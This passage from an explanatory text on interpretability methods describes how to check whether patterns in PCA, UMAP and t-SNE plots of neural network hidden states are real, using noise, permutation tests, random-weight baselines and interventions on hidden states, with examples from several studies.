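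One way to test for false structure is to change the data before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some points. In experiments, noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure with little effect on quality scores. Larger changes tended to improve large-scale structure but damaged local neighbourhoods.

Leaving out points is a weak test if the samples overlap heavily. Two random 90% samples, for example, share about 90% of their points. It is usually easy to run more texts through the model and fit UMAP to two separate sets of hidden states instead. Including the same few hundred states in both sets makes it possible to align the plots.

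A pattern should also remain visible under reasonable changes to the settings, such as using 10, 15, 30 or 50 neighbours. Reporting all the values tried, including those at which the pattern disappeared, guards against the same bias that comes from choosing the clearest layer.

### Shuffled labels and matched controls

The basic test of whether a pattern holds more widely is to look for it in new texts. To judge how strong the pattern is, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels many times and compares the separation each time with that of the true labels. If 12 of 999 shuffles separate the groups at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. If the researcher used the labels to choose the axes, they have to choose the axes again after each shuffle.

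The shuffle should reassign labels to whole texts, not single tokens. Ten texts, five with each label, allow only 252 assignments, and swapping the two labels throughout leaves the separation unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Shuffling the labels of thousands of tokens individually would give a far smaller p-value, because tokens from the same text resemble one another. Almost any division of the ten texts would then look significant.

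Comparing the true labels with shuffled ones rules out chance, but not a confound such as length. If all the questions are short and all the statements are long, the true labels will separate the texts better than nearly every shuffle. Shuffling labels only among texts of similar length solves this when each length band contains both questions and statements. If length explains the whole separation, the true labels will separate the texts no better than these restricted shuffles. The same approach works for the source of a text or its final token.

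### A model with random weights

A transformer's hidden states have structure even when its weights are random. Occurrences of the same word start from the same embedding, attention mixes in earlier tokens, and a model like GPT-2 adds position vectors. If a pattern also appears in a random model, it isn't evidence of anything the trained model learned.

Comparing a trained model with a copy whose random weights have the same norms can help show whether a pattern comes from training. In one such comparison, the tokens of a text in GPT-2 Large are grouped with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and may leave some points out. Roughly half the tokens fall into clusters in both models, so clusters alone are weak evidence of an effect of training. The number and tightness of the clusters are more informative. The trained model has about 50 clusters, while the random one has fewer and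 tighter ones. By layer 5 of the random model, most pairs of tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

One interpretation is that the architecture makes token states more similar and training counteracts this. But the similarities were computed without centring the states, so an offset shared by all the states could produce them, as in the earlier example of cosine distance. The comparison needs to be repeated with centred states before it can show that the tokens have lost their differences. The criterion for counting clusters is also loose, since two tokens are enough to form one.

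*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with trained and random weights, then scored how well automatic explanations fitted the resulting features. The scores were similar for both in many settings, and the paper recommends random models as a routine baseline. A match with the baseline means that the score doesn't distinguish the trained model's features from those of an untrained network, though the features may still be meaningful.

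### Simplified models that fail on new data

A projection can pass every test on familiar texts and still omit information that the model depends on for other texts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running transformers on reduced representations.

One study trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. In the second layer, attention compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens to find the matching bracket. Low-dimensional plots of these vectors suggested that the model does this by encoding nesting depth in their direction and position in their length.

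Friedman and colleagues then projected the 32-dimensional queries and keys onto a few components, computed from 1,000 training sequences, and ran the rest of the model on the result. With four dimensions, the reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, it failed at depths of 11 and 12 in some cases that the original got right. The reduced vectors seem to have preserved whether a depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer differences between depths.

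A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. When the model had to repeat an earlier word, reducing one attention head to 16 dimensions left 75% of its predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. The gap was much smaller for spaces and reserved words, which depend more on nearby characters, so an average over all predictions would have partly hidden it. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap.

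One explanation is that components fitted to familiar data omit directions that matter only for new data. If so, adding new data to the fit set would help. But even a feature present in the fit set can have too little variance to appear in the first components, as in the networks with easy and hard features described earlier. A simplified model can also misrepresent the original by outperforming it. When Friedman and colleagues made attention choose a single token instead of spreading its weight, the model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

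These were small models, and the reduced vectors were queries and keys, not the residual stream. The test itself works for any PCA plot of hidden states. The researcher replaces each state with

h′ = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ)

where V contains the plotted components, lets the model continue, and compares its predictions with the original's on both familiar and new texts. There is no such formula for a standard t-SNE plot, because it has no map back to the full space.

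*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) later measured the same kind of mismatch for sparse autoencoders. Replacing hidden states with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's loss from 5.3 bits to 15.7 in the worst early case, but only to 6.2 in late layers. The smaller increase may not mean that the late reconstructions are more accurate, since errors there pass through fewer blocks before the output. Barez and colleagues point out that a safety check could therefore find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model even though the original has one.

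### Changing the hidden state

A researcher can test whether a model uses a pattern by changing the hidden state along the displayed direction while the model runs and measuring the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how models represent whether an answer is correct, uses three kinds of change because each tests something different.

| Change | New hidden state | Question |
|---|---|---|
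| Steering | h + αv | Does movement along v affect the output? |
| Swapping | h with its coordinates in a few directions taken from another text | Do these directions carry the difference between the texts? |
| Erasure | h − (v · (h − μ))v | Does the model need this direction? |

The size of the change matters because a state far from any normal one may disrupt the model, whatever the direction means. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the change in units of the average distance between two languages, so a value of 1 moves a typical English state to the usual position of, say, French. It tests values up to 30. If the languages are 4 apart, a value of 30 shifts the state by 120, which is far outside the normal range.

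The study therefore compares each shift with shifts of the same length in random directions. This control is necessary but fairly weak, because MLPs can shrink changes along random directions much more than changes along principal components. A shift along another principal component with similar variance is a stricter control.

Testing a curve requires a different intervention from testing a straight axis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides quantities such as temperature into 5 to 10 bins, finds the average hidden state in each, and moves a state from one average to the next. If the model uses the curve, its output should change in the same order as the bins.

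In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states. In text with a fixed line width, predicting a line break requires tracking the number of characters already in the line. They averaged the layer 2 states for each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the first three showed a helix-like curve.

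The shape alone would be weak evidence, since PCA also produces smooth curves from random walks. But when they erased these components, using the erasure of random directions as a control, the model's predictions became much worse mainly where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt with 42 characters on the current line and replaced the average hidden state for 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six plotted components.

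### A spiral tested against its rivals

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tests several geometric accounts against one another. The network is an LSTM, an older design that keeps one running state instead of a hidden state for every token. It reads a word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds), and a decoder then repeats the word from the final state. The state has to record both the phonemes and their order, or the decoder would produce the same output for "gum" and "mug".

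The onion hypothesis, an earlier proposal, is that the direction of a phoneme's vector encodes the phoneme's identity and the vector's length encodes its position. Momeni and colleagues measured how each phoneme changes the state. The changes did get smaller later in the word, but the same phoneme changed the state in different directions at different positions. They therefore proposed a spiral, in which the direction rotates as the length shrinks.

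The surrounding phonemes could also have caused the change in direction, so they tested the accounts by editing the state:

z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

The vectors x represent the old and new phonemes, ⊙ denotes multiplication dimension by dimension, and φ(p) adjusts the change to position p. In the spiral account, φ(p) also rotates the change. An edit might turn "plant" into "plint", and it succeeds only if the decoder produces every phoneme correctly. In another account, each position has its own set of directions, which the researchers swap between words.

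| Account | Result is an invented word | Result is a real word |
|---|---|---|
| Own directions for each position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Own directions for each pair of positions | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Onion | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral has fewer parameters than the onion (896 against 1,024), so extra flexibility doesn't explain why it does better. Removing the rotation from the spiral lowered accuracy on invented words from 72% to 64%. Three networks with random weights showed no decline in the size of the changes, which suggests that the trained network learned this decline.

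The advantage nearly disappears when both the original and the target are real words from the training set, where the spiral scored 99.6% and the onion 99.4%. Accuracy also depends on which sound sequences the decoder can produce. Excluding invented words with three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in training raised the spiral's score from 72% to 87%, so some failed edits may have put the right information into the state even though the decoder produced the wrong word.

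A looser model, which learned φ for each position without assuming a shape, with only a limit on the number of directions, scored 78.0% against the spiral's 72.9% in the same comparison. Its learned values also rotated with position. This is better evidence for the spiral than the spiral model's own plot, because the spiral model's formula includes the rotation. But the higher score means the spiral leaves out something that affects the output. The results also come from a single network, and a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it relies less on storing a whole word in one state.

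### Why a successful intervention leaves the plot incomplete

An intervention can succeed even when the plot shows only part of what the model uses. Suppose a model stores the same information in dimensions 1 and 2 and bases its answer on their sum. Changing dimension 1 changes the answer, so a plot of dimension 1 passes the test although it omits half of the mechanism. Erasing dimension 1 could leave the answer intact because dimension 2 still carries the information, so an erasure that doesn't change the answer doesn't prove that a direction is unused.

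Gurnee and colleagues caution that principal components found using one feature may also carry other information. They consider this less of a problem for character counts, which are relevant at nearly every token, but an intervention on a rarer feature could work by changing that other information.

An intervention can succeed through directions that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose dimension 1 is 1 for questions and −1 for statements, but no later layer reads it. Dimension 2 is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. A question then has the state (1, 0) and a statement has (−1, 0). Replacing the question's coordinate along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the statement's moves the question to (0, −1). The output changes because dimension 2 is now −1, although neither dimension normally makes the output differ between questions and statements.

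Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for methods that search for directions that change the output when swapped. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept, and that the reported cases came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The example is still possible in principle, but testing each dimension separately would expose it, since changing dimension 1 alone has no effect. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026), a study of forecasting models, states the same limit for its own interventions, which measure the effect of modifying a hidden state but don't show whether the model naturally uses the direction.
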